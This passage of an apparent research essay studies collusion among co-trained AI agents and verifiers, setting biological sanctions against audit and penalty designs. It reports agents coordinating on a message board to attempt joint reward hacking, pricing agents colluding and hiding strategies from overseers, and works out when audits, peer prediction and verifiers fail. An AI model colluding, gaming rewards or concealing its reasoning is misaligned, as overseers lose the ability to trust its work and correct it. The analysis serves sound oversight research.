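The effort apparently brought no mutual gain, since OpenAI says it did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how the agents had obtained those answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR did not notice agents free-riding on the group's work. Similar cooperation may have earned rewards during training, but neither account compares the rewards of agents that communicated with those of agents that didn't.

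It is uncertain how much these agents depended on their partners. METR judges that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent working alone probably couldn't have. But newcomers could read the board and join in quickly, so replacing one agent with a fresh copy might have made little difference. OpenAI's repairs in early July happened to wipe an earlier message board, but agents had built another by July 8. In the peer-checking game, agents with no memory go back to following the rule, whereas the message-board agents seem to have started out ready to communicate, probably because of their weights.

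Under a definition based on payoffs, this was a failed attempt at joint reward hacking, and it is unclear whether it was ever collusion. This is a weakness, since deliberate and seriously harmful cooperation can fall outside the definition just because the agents misjudged what would be rewarded.

The evidence about causes also has limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5% of the agents involved were running that model. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own account.

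Agents in both the game and the incident often had no honest way to get a good score. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of training rewards for agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. PROVE makes a similar change on a much smaller scale, so that an agent no longer loses anything by rejecting work for lack of evidence.

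## How sanctions keep partners cooperative in nature

PROVE changed how agents behaved by changing the reward for each verdict. Sanctions in nature also work through payoffs, so they don't require a root bacterium to understand what its host needs. If a strain loses more than it gains by withholding nitrogen, it leaves fewer descendants and becomes rarer.

### When a sanction works

Suppose a symbiont receives resources worth B from its host and pays a cost, c, to help it. A cheat saves c, but the host then withholds resources worth L. The cooperator ends up with B − c and the cheat with B − L, so cooperating pays better if

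L > c

Suppose each symbiont receives a benefit B of 10 from the host, and a cooperator gives up c, which is 2, by cooperating. The host must then withhold more than 2 from cheats to leave them worse off than cooperators. If it withholds only 1, a cheat gets 9 and a cooperator gets 8. Giving every symbiont more doesn't help, because the cheats receive the increase too. Christian and Bever's threshold for a plant's fidelity is a version of this condition written in growth rates.

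A symbiont can also cheat a little. One that does 90% of the work saves 0.2 and keeps that gain if the host reacts only to large shortfalls. Oono, Muller and colleagues therefore argue in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (2020) that sanctions may have to respond to even small differences between partners.

### What legumes do to poor nodules

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans sanction bacteria that take the plant's carbon without fixing nitrogen (turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use). A naturally poor strain might differ from a good one in other ways, so they used one good strain throughout and replaced the air around some of the nodules with argon and oxygen. With almost no nitrogen gas available, the bacteria in those nodules fixed about 1% of the usual amount.

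The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole plants, in half of a plant's roots and in single nodules. This cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Bacteria from nodules that fixed nitrogen also survived better than bacteria from nodules that didn't when the researchers kept both groups in sand for five months.

The plant seemed to punish the bacteria mainly by restricting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and contained less of it. If a shortage of sugar had been limiting the bacteria, oxygen would have built up inside the nodules because the bacteria would have used less of it.

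A lack of nitrogen might have held the bacteria back directly, without any sanction. Kiers and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would let the bacteria quadruple in ten days. A bigger limitation is that these bacteria probably saved less energy than real cheats would, because the enzyme that fixes nitrogen still spends energy in argon, making hydrogen. The experiment therefore shows that L is substantial, but doesn't fully test whether L exceeds c.

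Mutants without a working enzyme are more realistic cheats. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave peas strains of rhizobia that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed and in a fluorescent tag. In a pea nodule, some bacteria swell into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen but can never reproduce, while others stay small and can return to the soil.

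After 28 days, nodules with the non-fixing strain had far fewer bacteroids than nodules with the normal strain, but more bacteria that could reproduce. These reproductive bacteria were unusually small, a sign of starvation, and an earlier experiment from the same laboratory found that their numbers had collapsed by day 56. Cheating would therefore appear to benefit the bacteria at day 28 but harm them by day 56. Their evolutionary success depends on how many survive to leave the nodule and infect new plants.

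Pea plants sanction a bacterial strain based on how much nitrogen it fixes relative to other strains on the same plant. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (Underwood and Poole, 2026) used nodule size to detect sanctions, since earlier work had linked it to carbon supply. A strain that fixed 67% of the normal amount had smaller nodules when it shared a plant with the normal strain than when it was alone, but its nodules did not shrink significantly when it shared with a strain that fixed only 43%. When the researchers put the normal strain and the 43% strain on separate halves of the roots, in separate pots, the 43% strain still had smaller nodules, so the comparison extends across the whole root system.

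Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, studied root nodules that fix no nitrogen in barrel medic, a relative of alfalfa. They used both mutant bacteria that cannot fix nitrogen and normal bacteria kept in argon, which gave them no nitrogen to fix. In the mutant's nodules, the plant kept carbon stored as starch instead of breaking it down to feed the bacteria as it normally would. Sugar levels fell under both treatments. The plant also made less of the proteins that support the partnership, including those that carry oxygen, and more of many proteins that defend it against disease.

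Yet most of the bacteria stayed alive. Chen and colleagues think that the plant restricts their growth mainly by feeding them less well and protecting them less from stress. The bacteria also made fewer of the proteins used in symbiosis and more of those used for moving and dividing, so each partner's withdrawal may reinforce the other's.

### Fungi and figs

A nodule confines its bacteria to one plant, but a mycorrhizal fungus can connect to several. In 2011, Toby Kiers, Heike Bücking and colleagues asked whether such a fungus could also reward good partners. They grew barrel medic with three closely related fungi that differed in how readily they shared phosphorus. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes how they gave one partner labelled carbon or phosphorus to trace what it passed on.

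In experiments on mycorrhizal fungi, plants sent more carbohydrate to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. Newswise's *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi* reports that fungi also sent more phosphorus to the carrot roots, grown in dishes, that supplied more carbohydrate. Either partner could therefore receive less if it gave less. The plant ecologist Alastair Fitter told The Scientist that the result contradicted the usual view that the plant is in control. But the experiments covered only a few species, and Florian Walder and Marcel van der Heijden argued in 2015 that reciprocal rewards explain only some mycorrhizal exchanges.

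Fig trees provide a better test of the condition L > c, because the cost of helping differs between the wasp species that pollinate them. A female wasp enters a fig, which is a closed cluster of tiny flowers, and lays eggs in some of them. In some species, she gathers pollen before entering and places it on the flowers, which takes time and energy. In others, pollen sticks to her body, so she would save almost no time or energy by leaving it behind.

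In 2010, Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared wasps with and without pollen in six pairs of fig and wasp species. Where wasps pollinated actively, those without pollen left fewer offspring, partly because trees dropped unpollinated figs and the larvae inside died. Where pollination was passive, the researchers found no such sanction. They found wild wasps without pollen only in the actively pollinating species, and these wasps were rarer where sanctions were stronger. The condition predicts this pattern, although six pairs are a small sample and related species may share a pattern for other reasons.

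### Cheats that share a nodule

A cheat can escape part of its sanction if the host punishes the whole group. Suppose each bacterium gets 10 units of carbon when all the bacteria in its nodule fix nitrogen, and fixing uses 2 units. The plant withholds up to 5 units from each bacterium, in proportion to the share of the nodule's bacteria that are cheats.

| Cheats in the nodule | Carbon for each bacterium | Cooperator keeps | Cheat keeps |
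|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | – |
| 10% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 5 | – | 5 |

A cheat always keeps 2 units more than the cooperators in its nodule. But it does better than cooperators that have a nodule to themselves only if cheats make up less than 40% of its own nodule. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on how often the two strains share a nodule. If the strains are equally common and every mixed nodule is half cheats and half cooperators, cooperators do better on average when fewer than 60% of nodules are mixed.

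Nodules containing more than one strain are common enough to matter. Underwood and colleagues cite a study that found more than 20% of nodules were mixed. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports that when plants received both a normal strain and a non-fixing mutant, about 40% of nodules contained both, and the mutant outcompeted the normal strain inside them.

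Underwood and colleagues examined 21 mixed pea nodules and found no sign that the plant singled out the non-fixing strain for sanctions. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and plant cells housing either strain broke down at the same time. The non-fixing strain had more of the bacteria that can reproduce. The plant did sanction mixed nodules as a whole, but less severely than nodules containing only the non-fixing strain.

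The study concludes that sharing a nodule is not a very effective way for cheats to escape sanctions. This is reasonable when cheats make up a large part of the bacteria in the nodule. The experiment didn't test whether a small minority would escape, and the arithmetic suggests that such a minority has the most to gain.

Some legumes may sanction individual cells rather than whole nodules. *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* reports an experiment that followed *Mimosa* seedlings given equal numbers of fixing and non-fixing bacteria. Underwood and colleagues cite it as evidence that plant cells containing poor fixers can age early even when the rest of the nodule is healthy. Sanctioning individual cells might achieve little in peas, because pea bacteroids leave no descendants anyway. A sanction affects the next generation only if it reaches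 the bacteroids' relatives that can still reproduce, which cutting off the whole nodule can do.

### Punishment or ordinary feedback

In 2010, Glen Weyl, Megan Frederickson, Douglas Yu and Naomi Pierce disputed the claim that hosts have evolved to punish cheats. They used the economic theory of employment contracts to separate two explanations. They defined host sanctions as cases where the host gives up some fitness to punish a bad partner. Under partner fidelity feedback, the host needs no special adaptation against cheats. For example, a plant that already sends fewer resources to its unproductive parts would also starve a useless nodule.

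One study's model suggested that costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch. The study also found that published data on legumes, and on yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them, fitted feedback between partners better than punishment.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues can support either side. The rise in defensive proteins looks like an attack on cheats, but plants given a large dose of nitrogen fertiliser showed a similar rise, even though their bacteria could fix nitrogen and the plants just didn't need them. At least part of the response therefore seems to depend on whether the plant needs its bacteria, regardless of what they have done. A 2020 review, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, calls it "less clear" whether plants actively penalise nodules that fix nitrogen poorly.

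One reply is that a plant need not lose anything by imposing sanctions. *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) had already modelled how a plant could benefit directly from sending resources to its better nodules. Natural selection could then favour sanctions because they save carbon, and any effect on the bacteria's evolution would be a by-product. Both sides would then expect poor nodules to receive less, and would disagree mainly about why that response evolved.

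Underwood and Poole reply to a simpler version of the feedback argument, in which carbon flows to whichever nodule uses the most energy. They point out that a cheat could use plenty of energy by multiplying, so this system would send it carbon. This rules out a response based only on energy use, but Weyl and colleagues would still call it feedback if the plant had a general tendency to invest where nitrogen comes back.

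Feedback through the whole plant also weakens as more strains share it. Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, modelled a plant with n nodules, each containing one strain. A strain pays the full cost of its own nitrogen fixation, but the resulting plant growth benefits all n strains. In the simplest version of the model, fixation evolves from nothing only if

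b / n > c

where b is the strength of the benefit and c is the strength of the cost. If b is 3 and the plant has five nodules, c must be below 0.6. With 50 nodules, it must be below 0.06. Sanctions help in this model by lowering the effective cost of cooperating. A plant with many strains therefore needs some way to treat nodules differently, though this could still be the nodule-by-nodule feedback that Weyl and colleagues have in mind.

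If a sanction is any loss imposed on a partner because of its behaviour, a soybean sanctions its bacteria under either explanation. The origin of the response matters more to whether the response will last than to whether it counts as a sanction.

### Whether cheats gain anything

A second criticism is that many supposed cheats may just be bad partners. Frederickson argued in 2013 that cheats in yuccas, figs and legumes were too uncommon to have driven the evolution of sanctions. The hosts' responses might have existed first, or evolved to deal with other differences in partner quality. In 2015, Emily Jones and colleagues proposed that a cheat must have higher fitness than the average member of its population while lowering its partner's fitness. They reviewed several well-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners, but very little fitness data showing that any met this standard.

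The non-fixing mutants that outcompete normal bacteria inside mixed nodules partly answer this, because they show that withholding nitrogen can bring an advantage over close neighbours. But as the table shows, a strain can win inside every mixed nodule and still decline in the whole population. To meet the standard that Jones and colleagues set, researchers would have to follow both strains through infection, release into the soil and infection of the next plant.

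The rarity of cheats is also ambiguous evidence, because successful sanctions would make cheats rare. The fig wasps fit this explanation, since wasps without pollen were least common where sanctions were strongest. But Frederickson's argument about origins still stands, because a sanction can keep cheats rare today even if it first evolved for some other purpose.

### How sanctions decay

Sanctions that make cheats rare can stop being worth having. Suppose a plant loses 10 units to a cheat, and loses 0.5 by maintaining the ability to detect and sanction cheats, whether or not it meets one. If a share q of its partners would cheat, sanctions save up to 10q, so they are worth having only when q is above 5%. Below that share, plants without sanctions do better, so sanctions may decay until cheats return.

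How serious this problem is depends on how much sanctions reduce the plant's fitness and whether they also benefit it in other ways. If sanctions are part of a general tendency to invest in productive roots, as Weyl and colleagues suggest, plants would keep them even without cheats, whereas a mechanism that evolved only to catch cheats would be more easily lost.

Cheats may also never become rare enough for this to happen. Christian and Bever point out that a plant has to use carbon to build a home for its symbionts before it can tell how good they are. They extended their model to include this initial carbon, which goes to good and bad symbionts alike. Nonmutualists grow better on it, while mutualists do better on the carbon the plant allocates later. When both kinds of carbon are available, the two can coexist, so there are still nonmutualists for the plant to sanction.

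Plant breeding may have weakened sanctions in soybeans. Farmers often grow modern crops in soil with plenty of nitrogen, where a plant loses little by tolerating bad bacteria. In 2007, Kiers, Hutton and Denison compared six varieties representing 60 years of breeding. When the plants met a mixture of good and poor rhizobia, the older varieties as a group produced more seed than the newer ones. Relaxed selection on sanctions would explain this, but six varieties are too few to prove it. Newer varieties might also have become worse at keeping poor strains out in the first place.

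Sanctions can also weaken within a single plant's lifetime. Underwood and Poole gave peas the normal strain and the 43% strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. As the poorer strain occupied more of the nodules, its nodules grew larger, and when it dominated they were nearly as large as the normal strain's. This is probably because a plant with few good nodules can't get enough nitrogen from them alone and has to keep feeding the mediocre ones. A poor strain is therefore safest from sanctions once it has become common.

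### The parliament of genes

In these examples, the host sanctions a partner that gives it too little. When both partners gain by harming a third party, neither has a reason to sanction the other, so any enforcement has to come from the third party.

Selfish genetic elements, such as the Segregation Distorter complex in fruit flies, spread at the expense of an animal's other genes. In 1971, Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes", in which each gene follows its own interest but the majority combine to suppress one that harms the rest. The genes don't need to coordinate, because any mutation that blocks the selfish element can spread by itself if it helps its carriers enough.

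Thomas Scott and Stuart West modelled this idea mathematically in 2019. In essence, a suppressor gene spreads when it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a selfish element reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 10%, and suppressing it reduces the number by 2%. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome will then spread. If the element reduces the number by only 1%, the same suppressor won't spread, and the element will go unsuppressed.

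Scott and West also found that selection tends to push selfish elements towards greater distortion, which does more harm and makes suppression more likely. A mild element may escape suppression for a while, but a stronger version that spreads faster can replace it and then trigger suppression. In their model, the majority usually prevailed even over small groups of cooperating selfish genes.

The overseer of a co-trained system faces the same trade-off as the rest of the genome, between harm and the burden of preventing it, though this comparison is an inference. The overseer may reasonably tolerate collusion that does less damage than the checks needed to stop it. But further training may strengthen mild collusion, much as selection strengthens a selfish gene, and the overseer's checks won't improve unless someone improves them.

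## Penalties, audits and rewards for AI checkers

A bean plant receives nitrogen from its nodules all the time, so it can respond to each one. An overseer usually checks only a sample of its components' work, because establishing ground truth takes time or money. Most collusion then goes undetected, so the penalty for detected collusion has to be large enough to offset the low chance of being caught.

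### How large a penalty must be

Suppose collusion earns a component g more than honest work. The overseer audits a share q of its runs. An audit that finds collusion cancels the gain and imposes a penalty, F. On average, colluding then changes the component's reward by

(1 − q)g − qF

so collusion stops paying when

F > g(1 − q) / q

The table shows the penalty needed when the gain is 10.

| Share of runs audited | Penalty needed |
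|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 190 |
| 1% | 990 |

Audits also make mistakes. Suppose an audit detects real collusion with probability d and wrongly reports it in honest work with probability e. The condition becomes

F > g(1 − qd) / (q(d − e))

If 5% of runs are audited, and audits catch 80% of collusion but also flag 10% of honest work, the penalty needed rises from 190 to about 274. An honest component then loses about 1.4 points per run to false alarms, which may teach it to avoid anything that looks suspicious, such as approving difficult work. If audits flag honest work as often as collusion, no penalty is large enough to deter collusion.

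These conditions assume that a component responds to its average reward, but some training algorithms don't work that way. In group-relative policy optimisation, a run's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, in a group of 16 runs, eight might collude and earn 10 each while the other eight work honestly and earn 0. If the overseer audits 5% of runs, audits catch no colluders in about two-thirds of such groups. In those groups, every colluding run gets an advantage of +1 and every honest run gets −1.

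When an audit catches one colluder, the penalty of 190 also raises the standard deviation. The average advantage of the eight colluding runs is then only −0.16, and no penalty can push it below −0.26. Over many groups, training would therefore favour collusion however large the penalty.

If the overseer raised the audit rate to 20% of runs and kept the penalty at 190, training would on average discourage collusion. Developers could also leave out the division by the standard deviation, but rare, large penalties could then make learning erratic. These calculations assume one mix of runs and still need to be tested in an experiment.

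### When the auditor can collude

If an overseer uses a learned model as the auditor, that model may collude too. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies the same problem in human organisations. It describes a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal. In a co-trained system, these are roughly the overseer, the generator and the verifier.

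In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. If the worker and engineer can't make side deals, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker earns more whenever the engineer hides a fault, and the two can share the extra money. The reports then contain no useful information, so the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the principal can observe some outcome that depends on the parts' true quality, he can also tie the engineer's pay to that outcome. Similarly, an overseer with access to ground truth can tie an AI checker's reward to it.

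The principal can also outbid the worker. If a report would cost the agent L, the agent will offer up to L for silence. Secret favours are often clumsy, so suppose the supervisor values them at only a share k of what they cost the agent. Honest reporting beats any side deal if the principal pays a disclosure reward, w, such that

w > kL

With L at 190 and k at 0.5, the reward must exceed 95. The principal must also be able to confirm the faults the supervisor reports, or the supervisor may invent some to collect the reward.

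This condition makes large penalties less attractive. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) points out that raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the paper's model, the harshest possible deterrence is therefore not the best policy. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but don't collude, and the best contract may include random external audits. An overseer could similarly let a learned verifier judge every answer and have a person or a test program recheck a random sample.

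Outbidding bribes is also wasteful when many auditors would refuse them anyway. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both. Allowing some collusion can then be better, although it weakens deterrence. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal who can't commit to auditing in advance. If the agent can easily compromise the auditor, the auditor may be useless even when fraud carries very stiff sanctions. They too make a case for independent external audits.

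A supervisor can also collude by not checking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misreporting an inspection's findings from agreeing beforehand not to inspect. A verifier that recognises an error and approves it anyway might leave evidence in its written reasoning, but one that has stopped checking won't, because it never found the error. A reward for disclosing faults can discourage both kinds of collusion if checking takes little effort. If the reward is 95 points per fault and 10% of answers contain faults, a reliable check earns the verifier 9.5 points on average.

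### When the overseer pays the bribe

Tirole observes that most side payments in organisations aren't money. Workers may reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining, and long relationships make such understandings easier to enforce. He therefore suggests rotating supervisors and using outsiders, such as consultants, who have little time to build up favours.

Co-trained components may not need to exchange anything, because the training signal itself can pay the verifier for silence. Suppose the verifier receives a share s of whatever the generator earns. A report that costs the generator L then costs the verifier sL, so the disclosure reward must satisfy

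w > sL

If the generator and verifier share the reward fully, s is 1 and the disclosure reward must exceed the generator's entire loss. Moving verifiers around doesn't help, because each new one would receive the same share. But the overseer controls s, whereas Tirole's principal can't easily control secret favours. Rewarding the verifier only for accurate verdicts, as in *V1*, sets s to zero.

Shared penalties cause a similar problem. If the overseer penalises both components by F when it discovers collusion, a verifier that reports its partner also penalises itself. An honest component can also be penalised for its partner's behaviour, much as good bacteria are harmed when a plant sanctions a mixed nodule. The overseer can exempt a component that reports its partner, but it still needs a way to check the report.

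### Paying verifiers to agree

When ground truth is scarce, the overseer might have several verifiers judge the same answers, then compare their verdicts. Peer prediction methods reward verifiers based on this comparison. In the simplest version, a verifier earns a point whenever its verdict matches another's. If the others judge honestly, an honest verdict is the most likely to match, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

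Approving everything is an equilibrium too. If all the others say yes, a verifier that finds an error and says no merely loses a point. Some versions therefore try to pay only for informative agreement:

reward = actual agreement − agreement expected by chance

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each verifier says yes. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and two verifiers each judge 80% of answers correctly, with independent mistakes. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of answers. Suppose also that half of the answers use bullet points, regardless of whether they are correct.

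| How both verifiers judge | Actual agreement | Expected by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Say yes to everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say yes to bullet points | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for approving every answer. But the checker now gets more reward, with less effort, for looking for bullet points than for checking the answers.

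Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. Their motivating example is students who grade one another's essays and could save effort by agreeing on something superficial, such as length. The proof covers any method that uses only the judges' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how the judges' information is distributed. For every such method, there are situations in which all the judges would do better by agreeing on an easily observed cue than by working honestly, because nobody can tell from the reports alone which information they reflect.

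Occasional checks against the truth solve this problem, and Gao and colleagues asked whether peer prediction reduces the number of checks needed. They compared it with a simpler scheme that pays judges for matching the truth when checked and a fixed amount otherwise. Let p be the share of reports checked, c the cost of judging carefully, and Δ the extra reward that careful judging earns on a checked report. Under the simpler scheme, careful judging is best whatever the others do if

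p > c / Δ

In the example, suppose a verifier earns 1 point for matching the truth, and the effort of judging carefully is equivalent to losing 0.03 points. Careful verifiers match the truth 80% of the time and those that look for bullet points match it 50% of the time, so Δ, the difference between these rates, is 0.3. The overseer then needs to check just over 10% of reports (0.03 / 0.3) to make careful judging worthwhile.

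If unchecked reports earn the peer-prediction reward instead of a fixed amount, verifiers earn 0.32 more per unchecked report by looking for bullet points than by judging carefully. The overseer would then have to check more than 56% of reports for the verifiers to do better by all judging carefully.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no peer-prediction method of this general kind that they knew of could reduce the checking required. Peer prediction has to draw a whole group away from its most rewarding uninformative agreement, whereas the simpler scheme has to motivate only one judge at a time. In the deterrence condition, rewarding agreement raises g, the gain from collusion.

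The proof assumes that judges may settle on the arrangement that rewards them most, but in practice they may not. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction, and another in which people colluded to give uninformative answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models. A model with about 7 billion weights helped score answers from three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion. The larger models received higher scores across 85 subject areas, and scores rose with accuracy. Agreement can therefore be informative even when a weak model helps judge it. But the test used ready-made models that hadn't been adapting to one another to raise their scores, so it doesn't show whether verifiers trained together for a long time would settle on a low-effort cue.

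### Written rules and enforced rules

Several groups have tested sanctions on language models in simulated markets and shared tasks. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI firms sold two products and could collude by each taking over one, which reduces competition in both.

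The researchers compared a market without rules, one where each firm's prompt banned collusion, and one where a program enforced the rules. The program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. The researchers ran each version 90 times, spread over six pairings of models.

| Rules | Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
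| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had little overall effect. When both firms ran GPT-5 Mini, the average level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement reduced the average level in all six pairings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a deterrence condition in which a firm keeps its collusive profit even when it has to pay:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability of a sanction, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit in a round, with a minimum of $200. Suppose collusion raises profit from 100 to 120. A 35% fine costs 42, so it deters collusion if it follows at least 48% of collusive rounds. A 100% fine needs to follow only 17% of them. The system imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the experiment tested frequent enforcement and provides little evidence about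 rare audits.

The program was designed to avoid false alarms, so it missed some early collusion. A more serious limitation is that it monitored how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised, the same two features the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while still holding back output. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a related objection to judging collusion by market outcomes. It defines collusion by how firms would react to each other, such as whether one would retaliate if its rival cut prices, and high prices alone can't show that.

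Models can also respond very differently to the same kind of oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of models set prices under three kinds of oversight: logging their decisions, asking them once to revise a price, or vetoing it.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought prices to the competitive level |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | A request to revise pushed prices past the competitive level |
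| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed above the competitive level under all three |

Anto and Vazquez report that vetoes had an effect of −0.89 on an index of excess pricing, while revision had an effect of −0.46. GPT-5.4 mini set its prices just below the regulator's cap. Some agents' public explanations left out strategies that appeared in their private notes, and sometimes even the notes didn't make the strategy clear. An overseer who judged compliance by what the agents wrote could therefore be badly misled.

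An overseer can also lower prices without punishing anyone. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two unregulated sellers given one of the prompts charged prices 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Adding a third seller brought prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market. The third seller priced around the competitive level for two sellers rather than aggressively undercutting the others. A co-trained system might use an extra verifier in a similar way, but only if that verifier didn't share the others' reward.

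### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tried to make colluders report each other. Ten simulated agents competed for tasks that each paid 100. Every agent paid a deposit on joining and lost it if the system's manager confirmed that it had colluded. The first colluder to file a valid report received the other colluders' deposits. With n colluders and a deposit of D, the reward for reporting was

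(n − 1)D

Reports were anonymous, to prevent retaliation. A reporter also had to put down a second deposit, which it lost if the report proved false.

With no deposit, the agents always colluded. When the researchers minimised randomness in the models' outputs, collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 for Gemini and 2,000 for DeepSeek. With much more randomness, keeping collusion near zero for all three models required a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000.

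Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the scheme.

| Part removed | Model and deposit | Collusion with full scheme | Collusion without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | DeepSeek, 1,000 | 63% | 85% |
| Reward for reporting | GPT, 500 | 53% | 67% |

Without the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again once deposits passed 3,000, reaching 53% at 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment alone can't reliably prevent collusion. That conclusion may be too strong, because the rebound occurred in one model and nothing in the deterrence condition explains why a larger penalty would encourage collusion. The model may just have interpreted the rules oddly.

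The agents also don't seem to have followed the theory closely. Liu and colleagues calculate that, to deter collusion, the deposit should be at least half the number of tasks times the profit on each. With 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 2,000 is enough only if a task that pays 100 yields a profit of 4 or less. If the true profit was higher, the agents stopped colluding while it was still profitable.

The protection against false reports is weaker than it looks. If the manager accepts a false report with probability ε, the reporter expects

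ε(n − 1)D − (1 − ε)D

which is positive whenever ε exceeds 1/n. A false accusation that brings the reward for a group of five therefore pays if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that a large enough deposit prevents this, but a larger D increases the reward and the loss in the same proportion. The manager has to reject false reports reliably, which it does by watching whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted. The scheme tells the overseer where to look, but it still relies on the overseer being able to recognise collusion.

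### Taking back the gain

A small sanction can also be enough if it is quick and nearly certain. If colluders lose the gain from every act of collusion, q is 1 and any F above zero meets the deterrence condition.

*Restitution Over Deterrence* tested responses to overfishing in a simulated fishery shared by several AI agents. One greedy outsider was enough to end cooperation and empty the fishery within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return an offender's catch to the shared stock, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return of the catch worked less well.

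Returning the fish repairs the damage as well as removing the gain, which may explain why it worked better than expulsion. An overseer could copy this by withdrawing the reward for any answer that later fails a test and removing the answer from the training data. But the vote worked because most agents wanted to protect the fishery. If most of a group of verifiers were colluding, they could use the same vote against an honest one.

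### From prompted agents to co-trained ones

In these experiments, consequences that agents couldn't ignore generally changed behaviour more than instructions or social pressure did. But the size of the response, and sometimes the best kind of intervention, depended on the model. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other directly, and that models also differed in their tendency to collude. An overseer should therefore test a sanction on the components it plans to use.

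Most of this evidence comes from prompted agents, whose weights didn't change during the experiment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* studies language models trained by reinforcement learning, but it examines whether they punish each other for undercutting, not whether an overseer can deter them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using warnings, fines and recoveries as a training signal. PROVE has already shown that a reward based on evidence can reduce collusion by changing weights, though it scored every verdict.

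The difference between prompted agents and co-trained components matters most when audits are rare. A prompted agent can read about a large fine and avoid collusion without being fined. A co-trained component whose prompt doesn't describe the fine can learn only from the penalties it receives during training. If the first audit comes late, the component may already have been rewarded many times for colluding, and penalties may have less effect once collusion is established.

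## Choosing and screening partners

Penalties act on a partnership that already exists. An overseer can also intervene earlier, by deciding which components train together and which data they train on. Biologists distinguish these two kinds of control by when the host acts and what information it has. In partner choice, a host selects among candidates before exchanging resources with them, so it must rely on signs of their likely quality. With a sanction, the host responds to what a partner has already delivered.

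The signals used to screen partners can be misleading. Suppose half of the bacterial strains in the soil are good partners, and a plant admits any strain that makes a certain chemical signal. If 90% of good strains and 20% of bad ones make it, 82% of the strains admitted are good. If bad strains evolve to make the signal as often as good ones, that share drops to 50%, which is no better than admitting strains at random. Sanctions would still catch the bad strains, but only after the plant had used carbon to house them.

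### Markets and entry costs

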